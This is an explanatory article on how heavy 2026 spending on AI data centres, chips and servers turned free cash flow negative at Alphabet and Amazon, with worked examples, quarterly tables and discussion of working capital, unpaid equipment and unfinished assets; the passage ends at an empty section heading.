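# Negative free cash flow at Google and Amazon, and borrowing to pay for AI infrastructure

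## What is free cash flow, and how can a profitable company run out of it?

In 2026, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both began spending more cash on data centres, chips and servers for artificial intelligence (AI) than their businesses brought in, though both still reported large profits. They borrowed to cover the difference, and Alphabet also sold new shares.

Free cash flow, the figure that turned negative, is the cash a company has left from its ordinary business after paying for long-lived assets. Investors watch it because a company's profits can look healthy for years while its cash shrinks.

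### The companies

Alphabet is still largely a search business. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Google Search brought in $63.4bn of the company's $127.6bn of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Google Cloud is a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing from its own data centres. It brought in $30.7bn, more than double its revenue a year earlier.

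In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported sales of $201.9bn. Most of this came from its shops and warehouses, while $46.0bn, less than a quarter, came from its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS). But AWS produced most of the company's operating income, $17.8bn of $28.1bn. Operating income is the profit from running the business before interest, investment gains and tax.

Some of the cloud providers' largest customers are AI labs, which develop frontier AI models. The two most relevant here are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) listed multi-year commitments from both labs to use Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs. Alphabet and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, so Anthropic can appear in their accounts as both a customer and a shareholding.

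### The terms

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates from its ordinary activities, before it buys any long-lived assets. Customers' payments come in, and wages, suppliers' bills, electricity, interest and taxes go out. Capital expenditure, or capex, is the cash that the company spends on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, servers and chips. The definition of free cash flow follows from these two:

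Free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

The word "free" means that management can choose what to do with the money. It can repay debt, pay dividends, buy other companies, buy back the company's own shares or save. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, shows $28.3bn of share buybacks in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

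Buying a stake in another company does not count as capital expenditure, so if Amazon pays cash for shares in an AI lab, its cash balance falls but its free cash flow does not change.

Net income, the number that usually leads the news, is profit after all costs and taxes. It differs from cash mainly because of how accountants treat long-lived assets. A server works for several years, so it would be misleading to charge its whole price against one year's profit. Accountants instead charge a share of the price in each year of the server's useful life, and this yearly charge is called depreciation. The company spends the cash when it pays for the server, so recording depreciation later uses no cash.

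### A worked example

Suppose a firm earns $50bn in cash from its ordinary business in a year. In the same year it buys $60bn of servers, which it expects to use for six years, and pays for them immediately. This example ignores tax.

On the income statement, the firm spreads the $60bn over six years and charges $10bn of depreciation each year. Its pre-tax profit this year is $50bn minus $10bn, or $40bn. On the cash-flow statement, the firm deducts the whole $60bn in the same year, so its free cash flow is $50bn minus $60bn, or minus $10bn.

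If the firm buys nothing more and keeps earning $50bn a year, its total profit and total free cash flow over the six years are equal, because depreciation changes only when the spending is counted. Profit is $40bn a year, or $240bn in all. Free cash flow is minus $10bn in the first year and $50bn in each of the next five, which also comes to $240bn.

Now suppose that it buys another $60bn of servers every year. Free cash flow is minus $10bn each year. Profit falls gradually, because each purchase adds only $10bn to yearly depreciation. Depreciation rises to $20bn in the second year and $30bn in the third, so profit falls to $30bn and then $20bn. The firm doesn't report a loss until the sixth year, when depreciation reaches $60bn and the loss is $10bn, the same as the negative free cash flow in each year.

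That version is too gloomy as a forecast, since companies buy servers to earn more with them. But to report a $40bn profit again in the sixth year, this company would have to earn $100bn in cash from its business, twice what it earned at the start. When capital expenditure grows quickly, only a small part of each year's spending is deducted from that year's profit. The rest is deducted in later years, whether or not the servers bring in the expected revenue.

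Alphabet's accounts show a similar gap. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, put the company's capital expenditure for July to September at $51.4bn and its depreciation of property and equipment at $8.4bn. Alphabet therefore charged about one dollar of depreciation for every six dollars it spent, the same ratio as in the first year of the example. The match is a coincidence, because Alphabet's charge covers equipment from many earlier years, its buildings last far longer than servers, and land does not depreciate.

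### Adding a gain on paper

Suppose the firm also owns shares in another company, which rise in value by $30bn during the year, and it sells none of them. The rise is an unrealised gain, an increase in the recorded value of an investment that the owner still holds. For many shareholdings, accounting rules count such gains as profit.

| $bn, first year | Shares unchanged | Shares rise by $30bn |
|---|---|---|
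| Cash earned from the business | 50 | 50 |
| Depreciation | −10 | −10 |
| Unrealised gain | 0 | 30 |
| **Pre-tax profit** | **40** | **70** |
| Operating cash flow | 50 | 50 |
| Capital expenditure | −60 | −60 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−10** | **−10** |

If the shares a firm holds rise in value by $30bn, its profit can go from $40bn to $70bn without giving it any more cash to spend. It would have to sell the shares to get the cash, and the price might have changed by then.

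Something close to this happened at Alphabet between April and June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company earned $112.1bn in the quarter, including a net gain of $98bn that came mainly from investments. btw.media reported that capital expenditure exceeded operating cash flow in the same quarter. Paper losses can also lower profit without using cash, as happened in the following quarter. Alphabet booked an $8.7bn paper loss on its shareholdings, which, as Gerut noted, pulled earnings per share down even though operating income was 30% higher than a year before.

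A cash-flow statement makes these corrections. It usually starts with net income, adds back charges that used no cash, and subtracts gains that brought in none. For the invented firm, $70bn of net income plus $10bn of depreciation minus the $30bn gain equals the $50bn that the business earned in cash.

Amazon's statement for April to June 2026 follows the same method, with more adjustments. Amazon started with net income of $62.6bn. It subtracted $53.4bn of non-operating income, most of it from the rising value of its investments in Anthropic, and added back $20.0bn of depreciation and similar charges. It also added back $17.7bn of deferred tax, which is tax already charged against profit but not yet due, and $6.0bn of pay that employees received in shares. Finally, it subtracted $7.6bn for changes in working capital, which is the money tied up in unsold goods and unpaid invoices, less what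 the company owes to suppliers and others. This left operating cash flow of $45.4bn, which was well below net income and much closer to what Amazon could spend.

Working capital can change operating cash flow even when the business is doing no better or worse. A company that builds up inventory, or waits longer for its customers to pay, ends the quarter with less cash even if its sales are excellent.

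### Neither a loss nor insolvency

Negative free cash flow differs from both a loss and insolvency. A company makes a loss when its costs for a period exceed its income, with the price of long-lived assets counted gradually as depreciation. It is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. The invented firm's negative free cash flow means only that it paid out $10bn more than it took in. It still made a $40bn profit and has a hall full of new servers.

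A company can also report a loss while its free cash flow is positive. Suppose the firm buys servers for six years and then stops, and in the seventh year some customers leave, so it earns only $40bn in cash. It still has to charge $50bn of depreciation on its earlier purchases, so it reports a loss of $10bn. Its free cash flow is $40bn because it bought no servers that year, even though its business has weakened.

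The missing cash does have to come from somewhere, and there are essentially three places to find it:

- **Savings.** The company runs down cash and securities that it already holds. This costs little at first, but it can spend each dollar only once.
- **Debt.** The company sells bonds or takes out loans. It must then pay interest and eventually repay the money, whatever the new servers turn out to earn.
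- **New shares.** The company sells part of itself to investors. It owes them no repayment, but each existing share now carries a smaller claim on future profit.

Neither Alphabet nor Amazon was close to missing a payment in mid-2026. At the end of June, Alphabet held $242.5bn in cash and marketable securities, partly because it had just raised a large sum from investors, and Amazon held $123.0bn. A quarterly shortfall of several billion dollars is uncomfortable for companies of that size, but they can sustain it for a long time.

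Negative free cash flow also doesn't show whether the spending is wise. A company can report the same figure whether customers are waiting for its new data centres or nobody will use them. Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst whom Gerut quoted after Alphabet's third-quarter results, thought Alphabet had trouble with how to pay for its expansion but no trouble finding demand for it. He may be right about the demand, but the evidence has to come from customers and contracts, because free cash flow doesn't measure demand.

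### A quarter at Alphabet, a year at Amazon

Alphabet's headline free cash flow figure covers a single quarter, while Amazon's covers the trailing twelve months, the sum of the latest four quarters. In late October 2026 the figures were minus $9.1bn for Alphabet and minus $42.4bn for Amazon. Comparing them directly would make Amazon's shortfall look nearly five times as large as Alphabet's.

News reports make it easy to compare cash flows from different periods by mistake. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) gave Amazon's outflow over twelve months and, a few paragraphs later, said Alphabet had burned through more cash "during the latest quarter". Both statements are accurate, but a reader in a hurry may not notice that they cover different periods.

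The comparison between the two companies changes when both are measured on the same basis. The Alphabet figures below come from btw.media and Rijo, and the Amazon figures come from its own releases. Amazon's single-quarter figure was calculated by subtracting amounts in its cash-flow statement.

| Free cash flow, $bn | April–June 2026 | Twelve months to June 2026 | Twelve months to September 2026 |
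|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −5.9 | +53.3 | +19.7 |
| Amazon | −7.7 | −7.6 | −42.4 |

Alphabet and Amazon had free cash flow shortfalls of about the same size between April and June. Their free cash flows over the twelve months to June differed by about $61bn, because Alphabet had started from a far stronger position. Alphabet's free cash flow was still comfortably positive over the twelve months to September, even though it had been negative in each of the last two quarters.

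Each time a company reports, the newest quarter enters the trailing twelve-month total and the same quarter of the previous year drops out. Alphabet's free cash flow was about $24.5bn in July to September 2025 and minus $9.1bn in the same months of 2026, so its twelve-month total fell by about $33.5bn, several times the quarter's actual shortfall. Amazon's total fell by $34.8bn at the same point in the year, which means its third quarter was $34.8bn worse than the third quarter of 2025, not that it ran short by that amount in those three months.

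Quarterly and twelve-month figures suit different purposes. Amazon's cash arrives unevenly over the year. Its operations brought in $26.0bn between January and March 2026 and $45.4bn in the next three months. A twelve-month sum smooths out such swings, which is useful for a retailer with a busy holiday season, but it is slow to show a change of direction, as it was for Alphabet. A quarterly figure reflects the change at once, but one large tax payment or a delivery of stock can distort it.

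The two companies also calculate free cash flow slightly differently. Alphabet's published figure equals operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. Amazon first reduces its capital expenditure by what it receives from incentives and from selling property and equipment. In the twelve months to June 2026, those receipts were only $4.0bn, compared with purchases of $173.0bn, but without them Amazon's free cash flow would have been minus $11.6bn instead of minus $7.6bn.

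## How did free cash flow turn negative at Alphabet and Amazon?

Capital expenditure more than doubled at both companies between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and operating cash flow didn't keep up. Amazon's operating cash flow grew, but much more slowly than its spending. Alphabet's fell in the latest quarter even though its earnings rose, because a lot of cash went into inventory, unpaid customer invoices, tax and other items.

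### Alphabet's five quarters

| Alphabet, $bn | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.2 |
| April–June 2026 | 39.0 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

The capital expenditure figures and the operating cash flows for both third quarters come from Rijo. The other three operating cash flows are calculated. Two come from splitting the $84.9bn Alphabet reported for the first half of 2026, using btw.media's figure of minus $5.9bn for second-quarter free cash flow. The third, for late 2025, comes from the twelve-month totals. Rounding could put these three figures out by about $0.1bn.

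Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from about half of its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2025 to 121% in the third quarter of 2026. It roughly doubled year over year in each of the last four quarters. As a share of revenue, it rose from 23.4% to 40.3% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. In the latter quarter, it exceeded the operating income of Google Services, the division that contains Search and YouTube, by $12.2bn.

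Alphabet's free cash flow fell by $33.5bn between the two third quarters. Higher capital expenditure accounts for $27.4bn of the fall, and lower operating cash flow for the other $6.1bn. Even if operating cash flow had stayed at $48.4bn, free cash flow would have been negative by about $2.9bn.

In the first half of the year, operating cash flow rose by a third, from $63.9bn to $84.9bn. Free cash flow still fell from $24.3bn to $4.3bn because capital expenditure more than doubled, from $39.6bn to $80.6bn.

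Alphabet's twelve-month free cash flow is still positive, at $19.7bn, only because of the last quarter of 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 the company spent $4.8bn more than its operations brought in, compared with a surplus of $48.7bn in the same months of 2025. The strong 2025 quarter will drop out of the twelve-month total when Alphabet reports full-year results. Rijo calculated that Alphabet needs to spend $63bn to $73bn in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for 2026. Even if it spends $63bn, operating cash flow would have to reach about $68bn that quarter to keep free cash flow for the year above zero, and the highest quarterly figure in the table is $52.4bn. The twelve-month figure will therefore very likely turn negative too.

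### Why Alphabet earned more and collected less

Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter of 2026, to $40.6bn, while its operating cash flow fell 13%. The table below shows the cash-flow items that account for the difference, using amounts that Rijo took from Alphabet's release. The row for deferred tax and other items is the remainder after accounting for the other rows.

| Alphabet, $bn | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Change |
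|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | 35.0 | 26.5 | −8.5 |
| Gains removed, or losses added back, on securities | −10.9 | 9.0 | +19.9 |
| Depreciation of property and equipment | 5.6 | 8.4 | +2.8 |
| Pay in shares | 6.4 | 8.6 | +2.3 |
| Deferred tax and other items | 8.5 | 7.2 | −1.3 |
| **Cash earned before working capital** | **44.6** | **59.7** | **+15.1** |
| Changes in working capital | 3.8 | −17.4 | −21.2 |
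| **Operating cash flow** | **48.4** | **42.3** | **−6.1** |

Alphabet's operating cash flow before changes in working capital rose 34% to $59.7bn, about as fast as operating income grew. That would have covered the quarter's capital expenditure with $8.4bn left over. But changes in working capital absorbed $17.4bn, whereas a year earlier they had contributed $3.8bn.

Timing explains only part of the $17.4bn. That part will come back within months, as customers pay their invoices. Another part is money that Alphabet has put into AI hardware but recorded under a different heading.

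#### Where the working capital went

The largest item was a $7.8bn increase in "other assets", a catch-all line where companies commonly record prepayments and deposits. The same line had already used $10.0bn of cash in the first half of the year. Unpaid customer invoices tied up another $3.9bn, as one would expect at a company whose cloud revenue has doubled in a year. Customers who paid in advance offset part of this by bringing in $2.6bn.

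Growth in inventory used $3.2bn of cash in the quarter, and inventory has grown faster than any other item on the list. Alphabet held $2.4bn of it at the end of 2025, $10.0bn in June 2026 and $13.3bn in September. Alphabet's release gives no reason for the increase, but Rijo pointed to a likely one, which is that Google has begun to sell complete systems built from its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs. The release describes those sales as a "meaningful contributor to revenue growth". Inventory also includes phones and other devices, so TPU systems probably explain most of the rise but not all of it.

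Alphabet accounts for a TPU differently depending on whether it uses the chip or sells it. If Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, the cost is capital expenditure. If Google builds the same TPU into a system for a customer, the cost goes into inventory and reduces operating cash flow until the customer pays. Free cash flow falls by the same amount either way. Capital expenditure therefore excludes the systems built for sale, and a reader who looks only at operating cash flow may mistake the growth in inventory for a weaker business. In the first nine months of 2026 Alphabet put $11.0bn into inventory, on top of $132.0bn of capital expenditure.

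The inventory could turn out to be good for Google. When customers pay for the systems it has already sold, Google will receive the full price, which should be more than they cost to build. If it can't sell any others at a good price, it could presumably use them in its own data centres, although it would then have bought capacity it had planned to sell.

Tax timing reduced Alphabet's operating cash flow by $3.7bn in the third quarter. This partly reversed the first half, when taxes that Alphabet owed but hadn't yet paid added $8.3bn. Over the nine months, tax timing still added $4.6bn, so the third quarter looks worse than that period as a whole.

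#### A flattering comparison

Alphabet (2025) recorded a $3.5bn fine from the European Commission as an expense in the third quarter of 2025. This lowered operating income for that quarter, so the later growth of 30%, which is measured against it, looks better than it was. Without the fine, operating income would have grown by about 17%.

An expense that a company has recorded but not yet paid also raises the working-capital line. Accrued expenses, the line where such bills usually go, added $8.1bn to Alphabet's cash flow in that quarter and subtracted $1.2bn a year later. If the $3.5bn fine was among them, working capital worsened by closer to $18bn than $21bn, and cash earned before working capital grew by about 24% instead of 34%. Operating cash flow is the same either way, because the two effects cancel.

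A new tax law also raised Alphabet's operating cash flow in the same quarter. From July 2025, American companies could deduct domestic research costs immediately and depreciate eligible equipment faster for tax purposes. The law delays tax payments without reducing the total tax a company owes over an asset's life, so it helps cash flow most while spending is rising.

#### The fine in July

Alphabet also reportedly paid a European Union fine of $5.2bn in July 2026. Without that payment, operating cash flow in the third quarter would have been $47.5bn, only 2% below the year before, and free cash flow would still have been negative, at about minus $3.9bn instead of minus $9.1bn. The fine would therefore explain most of the fall in operating cash flow and more than half of the quarter's shortfall in free cash flow.

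Adding this correction to the one for working capital would count the fine twice. Paying a fine that a company has already charged against profit is a working-capital outflow, so the $5.2bn would already be part of the $17.4bn. Whether to add the fine back at all is debatable. It is unrelated to the cost of data centres, but Alphabet had recorded another large fine only a year earlier, which makes it hard to treat this one as exceptional.

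### Amazon's slide

Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow has fallen in every quarterly report since the end of 2024, when it was $38.2bn. From then until September 2026, annual operating cash flow grew by 45%, from $115.9bn to $168.3bn, while annual capital expenditure, after sale proceeds and incentives, grew by 171%, from $77.7bn to $210.7bn.

When Amazon's free cash flow fell to $14.8bn in September 2025, Amazon (2025) attributed the decline mainly to a $50.9bn increase in purchases of property and equipment. A year later it gave much the same explanation, reporting a further increase of $94.8bn that it said "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". Operating cash flow rose by $37.6bn that year, enough to cover about 40% of the extra spending.

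The single quarters behind these twelve-month figures take some subtraction to find:

| Amazon, $bn | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure, net | Free cash flow | Free cash flow, trailing twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 1.3 | 14.8 |
| October–December 2025 | 54.5 | 38.5 | 16.0 | 11.2 |
| January–March 2026 | 26.0 | 43.2 | −17.2 | 1.2 |
| April–June 2026 | 45.4 | 53.1 | −7.7 | −7.6 |
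| July–September 2026 | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | −42.4 |

The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come directly from Amazon's cash-flow statements. Free cash flow was minus $17.2bn in the first quarter. Operating cash flow was $26.0bn, while purchases of property and equipment were $44.2bn, partly offset by $1.0bn of proceeds and incentives (Amazon, 2026).

In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's operations brought in $35.5bn, and its capital expenditure was $34.2bn, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). Amazon's *AMZN Q4 2025 Earnings Release* (2026) reports full-year operating cash flow of $139.5bn and free cash flow of $11.2bn. Subtracting the first three quarters from these totals gives the fourth-quarter figures.

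The latest quarter's figures are the twelve-month totals to September 2026 minus the three previous quarters. This gives capital expenditure of $75.9bn for the quarter. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, gives the same figure.

#### The first bad quarter

In April 2026 Amazon reported free cash flow of $1.2bn for the previous twelve months, even though the figure for the quarter that had just ended was negative $17.2bn. The twelve-month total was still positive because it included a $16.0bn surplus from the holiday quarter of 2025.

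Amazon's cash flow is normally weak at the start of the year because shoppers pay immediately in November and December, but Amazon doesn't pay many of its suppliers until the new year. In the first quarter of 2026, the fall in the amount it owed suppliers alone reduced operating cash flow by $8.7bn, compared with $9.0bn a year earlier. Free cash flow was also negative in the first quarter of 2025, at minus $7.2bn.

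In 2025, free cash flow was slightly positive in the second and third quarters, and the holiday quarter made up for the rest of the seasonal dip. In 2026, the shortfall lasted through the year instead of being seasonal. Free cash flow in the second quarter fell from a surplus of $1.1bn a year earlier to a shortfall of $7.7bn, and in the third quarter from a surplus of $1.3bn to a shortfall of $33.5bn.

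#### The jump in the third quarter

Amazon's capital expenditure rose by $22.8bn in a single quarter, more than its total increase over the previous three quarters. Amazon's building work seems unlikely to have accelerated that abruptly, so part of the jump was probably due to the timing of its payments. In the first half of 2026, the value of equipment that Amazon had received but not paid for grew by $20.6bn, and many of those invoices presumably came due over the summer.

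The timing of Prime Day, Amazon's yearly sale for subscribers, may also have contributed, though less. Amazon moved the sale from the third quarter to the second in most large countries. Customers pay for their orders before Amazon pays most of its suppliers, so the move would have brought cash in during the second quarter and sent some of it out to suppliers in the third. Operating cash flow in the third quarter was still 19% higher than a year before, so capital expenditure was by far the main cause.

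Amazon's plan suggests that its spending peaked for the year in the third quarter. The company had spent $172.2bn by the end of September, and D'Innocenzio reported that chief executive Andy Jassy still expected a total of $220bn for 2026. That leaves about $48bn for the fourth quarter, over a third less than in the third. Even so, fourth-quarter operating cash flow would have to reach about $64bn, up from $54.5bn a year earlier, just to keep twelve-month free cash flow at minus $42.4bn.

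### Spending outside the measure

In 2026 both companies also spent heavily on things that free cash flow doesn't count, and those outflows appear further down their cash-flow statements.

The largest outlays that free cash flow leaves out are acquisitions and stakes in other companies. Amazon spent $24.4bn on them in the second quarter, more than three times its free cash flow shortfall that quarter. Its total for the first half of 2026 was $39.8bn, up from $1.7bn a year earlier. Alphabet spent $33.7bn on acquisitions and intangible assets and $22.1bn on securities that don't trade on a public market, such as shares in private companies. Its spending on these two categories together was $2.7bn a year earlier.

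Free cash flow excludes these sums for good reasons. A large takeover happens once, and a shareholding may be easier to sell than a half-built data centre. But the exclusion matters when a cloud provider invests cash in an AI lab and the lab spends it on computing from the same provider. The lab's payments raise the provider's free cash flow, even though the investment didn't reduce it.

Free cash flow also leaves out employees' pay in shares and the cash Alphabet spends on the related tax. When employees receive shares, Alphabet holds some back and pays the employees' tax in cash, which the accounts class as a financing item. Net payments connected with share awards came to $12.1bn in the first half of 2026, more than double the $5.7bn of a year earlier and nearly three times the company's free cash flow for the period.

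Leases are currently the smallest of these items. Under a finance lease, a company treats the asset as though it had bought it with a loan, and repayments of the loan principal also count as financing. Amazon repaid $1.6bn of principal on finance leases and $0.3bn on similar obligations in the twelve months to June 2026. Subtracting both would have lowered free cash flow from minus $7.6bn to minus $9.5bn. Operating cash flow already deducts ordinary rent under operating leases, which was $15.5bn in the same period.

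| January–June 2026, $bn | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 4.3 | −24.9 |
| Acquisitions and private investments, net of sales | −54.1 | −39.8 |
| Net payments related to share awards | −12.1 | no such line |
| Principal on finance leases and similar obligations | no such line | −1.0 |
| **Free cash flow after these items** | **−61.9** | **−65.7** |

Alphabet had a small free cash flow surplus in the first half of 2026, while Amazon had a shortfall of almost $25bn. After these other items, the two companies had nearly the same shortfall. The bottom row comes closer than free cash flow to the amount of cash each company had to take from its savings or raise from investors. It isn't a better measure of what AI infrastructure costs, because the acquisitions include businesses bought for other reasons.

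#### Equipment that has arrived but isn't paid for

Unlike the items above, unpaid equipment eventually enters free cash flow. When a supplier delivers servers and sends an invoice, the purchase counts as capital expenditure only once the company pays. Such bills are normal for any company that buys on credit, but they distort free cash flow when purchases are growing quickly, because each quarter's payments partly reflect smaller orders from months earlier.

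At the end of June 2026, Alphabet hadn't yet paid for $29.1bn of the property and equipment on its books, up from $10.6bn a year earlier. Amazon discloses the change in its unpaid purchases instead of the total. They grew by $9.9bn in the first quarter of 2026, $10.7bn in the second and $29.3bn over the twelve months to June.

If both companies had paid promptly enough to keep these unpaid bills at their June 2025 level, Alphabet's free cash flow for the twelve months to June 2026 would have been $34.8bn instead of $53.3bn. Amazon's would have been minus $36.9bn instead of minus $7.6bn.

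Amazon's published twelve-month free cash flow slipped just below zero in June 2026, then fell by another $34.8bn in three months. With unpaid equipment counted as it arrived, the figure had already gone from plus $12.8bn in June 2025 to minus $15.7bn in March 2026 and minus $36.9bn in June. Most of the deterioration happened before the summer, but the published figure didn't fully reflect it until the autumn.

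### Amazon's earlier shortfall, in 2021 and 2022

Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow has been negative before. It fell below zero at the end of 2021, reached a low of minus $23.5bn in June 2022 and turned positive again in June 2023.

| Amazon, $bn | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Twelve months to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 66.1 | 46.3 | 46.8 | 84.9 | 168.3 |
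| Capital expenditure, net | 35.0 | 55.4 | 58.3 | 48.1 | 210.7 |
| Free cash flow | 31.0 | −9.1 | −11.6 | 36.8 | −42.4 |

Amazon's free cash flow turned negative then mostly because of its retail business. Online orders surged during the pandemic, and Amazon roughly doubled its warehouse network in about two years. Growth slowed as customers went back to physical stores, which left Amazon with more buildings and staff than it needed. Wages, fuel and freight also became more expensive.

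Amazon's shortfall is larger in dollars now than it was in 2022, but the company is also much larger. The outflow equalled about 4.8% of the previous twelve months' sales at its worst point in 2022, and about 5.3% in September 2026. Amazon recovered from the 2022 shortfall within a year.

In 2021, Amazon's operating cash flow fell by 30% while its capital expenditure rose by 58%. In the year to September 2026, its operating cash flow rose by 29%, so the shortfall in free cash flow came entirely from higher spending. The later shortfall is healthier because the existing business can support more debt than it could a year ago.

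Amazon's recovery in 2023 is a poor guide to how it might recover from the current shortfall. It ended the earlier shortfall by cutting capital expenditure by $10bn and letting demand catch up with the warehouses it had already built, and operating cash flow rose by $38bn in a single year. To close the present gap at the current level of spending, operating cash flow would have to rise by $42bn. But Amazon expects capital expenditure to increase significantly in 2027, according to 鲍's report on the earnings call.

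## What is the money buying, and why does spending run ahead of cash?

Most of the money buys servers and the data centres that house them. Alphabet and Amazon pay for both long before they can rent them out. Each year's purchases are also much larger than the previous year's, so payments for new sites exceed the cash from finished ones.

### Servers and buildings

Nearly all of Alphabet's capital expenditure goes on technical infrastructure, its name for servers, network equipment and data centres. The company has said on earnings calls that about 60% of this spending is for servers and 40% for data centres and networking. At that ratio, about $31bn of the third quarter's $51.4bn went on servers.

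At the end of June 2026, Alphabet's balance sheet included technical infrastructure in service that had cost $247.2bn. Servers and network equipment together made up about 60% of that, so servers alone made up less. New spending therefore leans more towards servers than the existing infrastructure does, partly because Alphabet retires servers after a few years and keeps the buildings.

The mix of equipment and buildings affects both future profit and future spending. Amazon depreciates servers and networking equipment over five or six years, heavy equipment for data centres and warehouses over ten to thirteen, and buildings over up to forty. A dollar spent on a six-year server therefore reduces yearly profit by almost seven times as much as a dollar spent on a forty-year building. Amazon will also have to replace the server several times to keep the building full. A cloud provider that stopped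 expanding would save the cost of new buildings but would still spend heavily on replacements.

### How much of Amazon's spending goes to AWS

Amazon's annual accounts show which part of the company receives its new property and equipment:

| Additions to property and equipment, $bn | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 24.8 | 53.3 | 96.5 |
| North America (mostly retail) | 17.5 | 24.3 | 35.9 |
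| International (mostly retail) | 4.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Corporate | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| **Total** | **48.3** | **85.8** | **142.4** |
| **AWS's share** | **51%** | **62%** | **68%** |

These totals include some leased property and equipment that Amazon had received but not paid for, so the 2025 total is higher than the $128.3bn of capital expenditure that year. The retail rows include a share of the servers that run Amazon's shops, so computing accounts for more than the 68% that goes to AWS.

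AWS accounted for about three quarters of the increase in 2025, but additions elsewhere in Amazon nearly doubled in two years, from $23.5bn to $45.9bn. Not all of Amazon's budget is for AI. The 2026 forecast also covers robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio noted. According to 鲍, Amazon's management said on the October earnings call that most of the roughly $220bn would go to AWS. If AWS received the same share of the total as in 2025, it would get about $150bn, leaving $70bn for everything else.

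### The same servers at a higher price

In February 2026, Amazon forecast capital expenditure of about $200bn for the year (Amazon, 2026). It raised the figure to $220bn in July, and Jassy attributed the increase to higher memory costs (Fortune, 2026). Every server needs memory chips to hold the data it is working on, and AI servers need a lot of them.

Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* (2026) also attributes the increase to memory prices. The higher forecast mainly reflects higher prices rather than higher demand. If memory prices explain all of the increase, Amazon is paying 10% more for the capacity it had already planned.

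Spending an extra $20bn on servers with a six-year life reduces free cash flow by the full $20bn but adds only about $3.3bn a year to depreciation. Amazon could recover the money by charging customers more, but contracts it signed before the price rise may not allow that.

### From the order to the customer's payment

A new data centre takes in money only at the end of a long sequence:

1. The company orders chips and other equipment well before it needs them, sometimes under long-term supply contracts, and some suppliers ask for a deposit.
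2. It buys land, secures an electricity supply and puts up the building. This can easily take two years, and contractors expect payment as the work proceeds.
3. Suppliers deliver the servers and send their invoices. Some of these fall due while engineers are still installing and testing the equipment.
4. The data centre goes into service. Customers can now rent the capacity, and the company starts to charge depreciation.
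5. Customers use the servers, receive an invoice, usually each month, and pay some weeks later. A five-year contract brings in its money over five years.

A signed contract doesn't shorten this sequence. Google Cloud's backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but Google has not yet earned, stood at $514bn in July 2026, according to chief executive Sundar Pichai in AllMind's transcript *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call* (2026). He also described the company as "supply-constrained". Google can't collect most of that money until it has provided the computing.

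Amazon describes the same shortage. Jassy said in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027, Fortune reported. By October Amazon was installing about 6,200 AI chips a day, and Jassy said that customers took up the capacity almost as fast. He has an interest in saying so, but AWS's 39% revenue growth supports his claim. The delay between spending and cash therefore seems to come mostly from building and installation, rather than from finished data centres standing empty.

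Some of the equipment will never be rented to customers. Alphabet also uses its servers to answer searches, run YouTube and train its Gemini models. Those servers may earn back their cost through advertising or subscriptions, or by keeping users from leaving for a competitor, but no invoice shows how much each one earned.

#### Alphabet's unfinished $122.8bn

Alphabet's balance sheet shows how much money is partway through this sequence. Its "assets not yet in service", the buildings it is still constructing and the equipment it hasn't started to use, rose 56%, from $78.6bn at the end of 2025 to $122.8bn in June 2026.

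| Alphabet, $bn | December 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical infrastructure in service, at cost | 203.7 | 247.2 | +43.5 |
| Offices and other assets in service, at cost | 62.8 | 57.1 | −5.7 |
| Depreciation charged so far | −98.5 | −105.9 | −7.4 |
| Assets not yet in service | 78.6 | 122.8 | +44.2 |
| **Property and equipment, net** | **246.6** | **321.2** | **+74.6** |

Alphabet's working infrastructure grew by $43.5bn in those six months, but the unfinished part grew by slightly more and now makes up 38% of its property and equipment, up from 32%. If working infrastructure kept growing at the same rate, Alphabet would need about 17 months to bring the $122.8bn of unfinished assets into service. The wait is probably somewhat shorter, because the growth figure is net of old equipment that Alphabet retired.

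Part of the $44.2bn probably came from Alphabet's purchase of Intersect, a renewable energy developer, in March, rather than from its own building work. The purchase added $5.1bn of property and equipment, some of it likely still under construction.

Unfinished assets carry no depreciation, which helps explain why profit has held up well. In the first half of 2026 Alphabet spent $80.6bn and charged $13.6bn of depreciation, or 17 cents for every dollar spent, down from 24 cents a year earlier. Depreciation rose by 43%, but spending doubled. If 60% of the $122.8bn of unfinished assets is servers that last six years, those servers alone will add about $12bn to yearly depreciation once they are running.

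Accounting rules also let a company add some of the interest on its borrowing to the cost of a data centre while it is under construction. Alphabet added $628m in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of its total interest, up from $171m a year earlier. It will deduct this interest from profit later, as part of depreciation.

#### Why growth makes the gap wider

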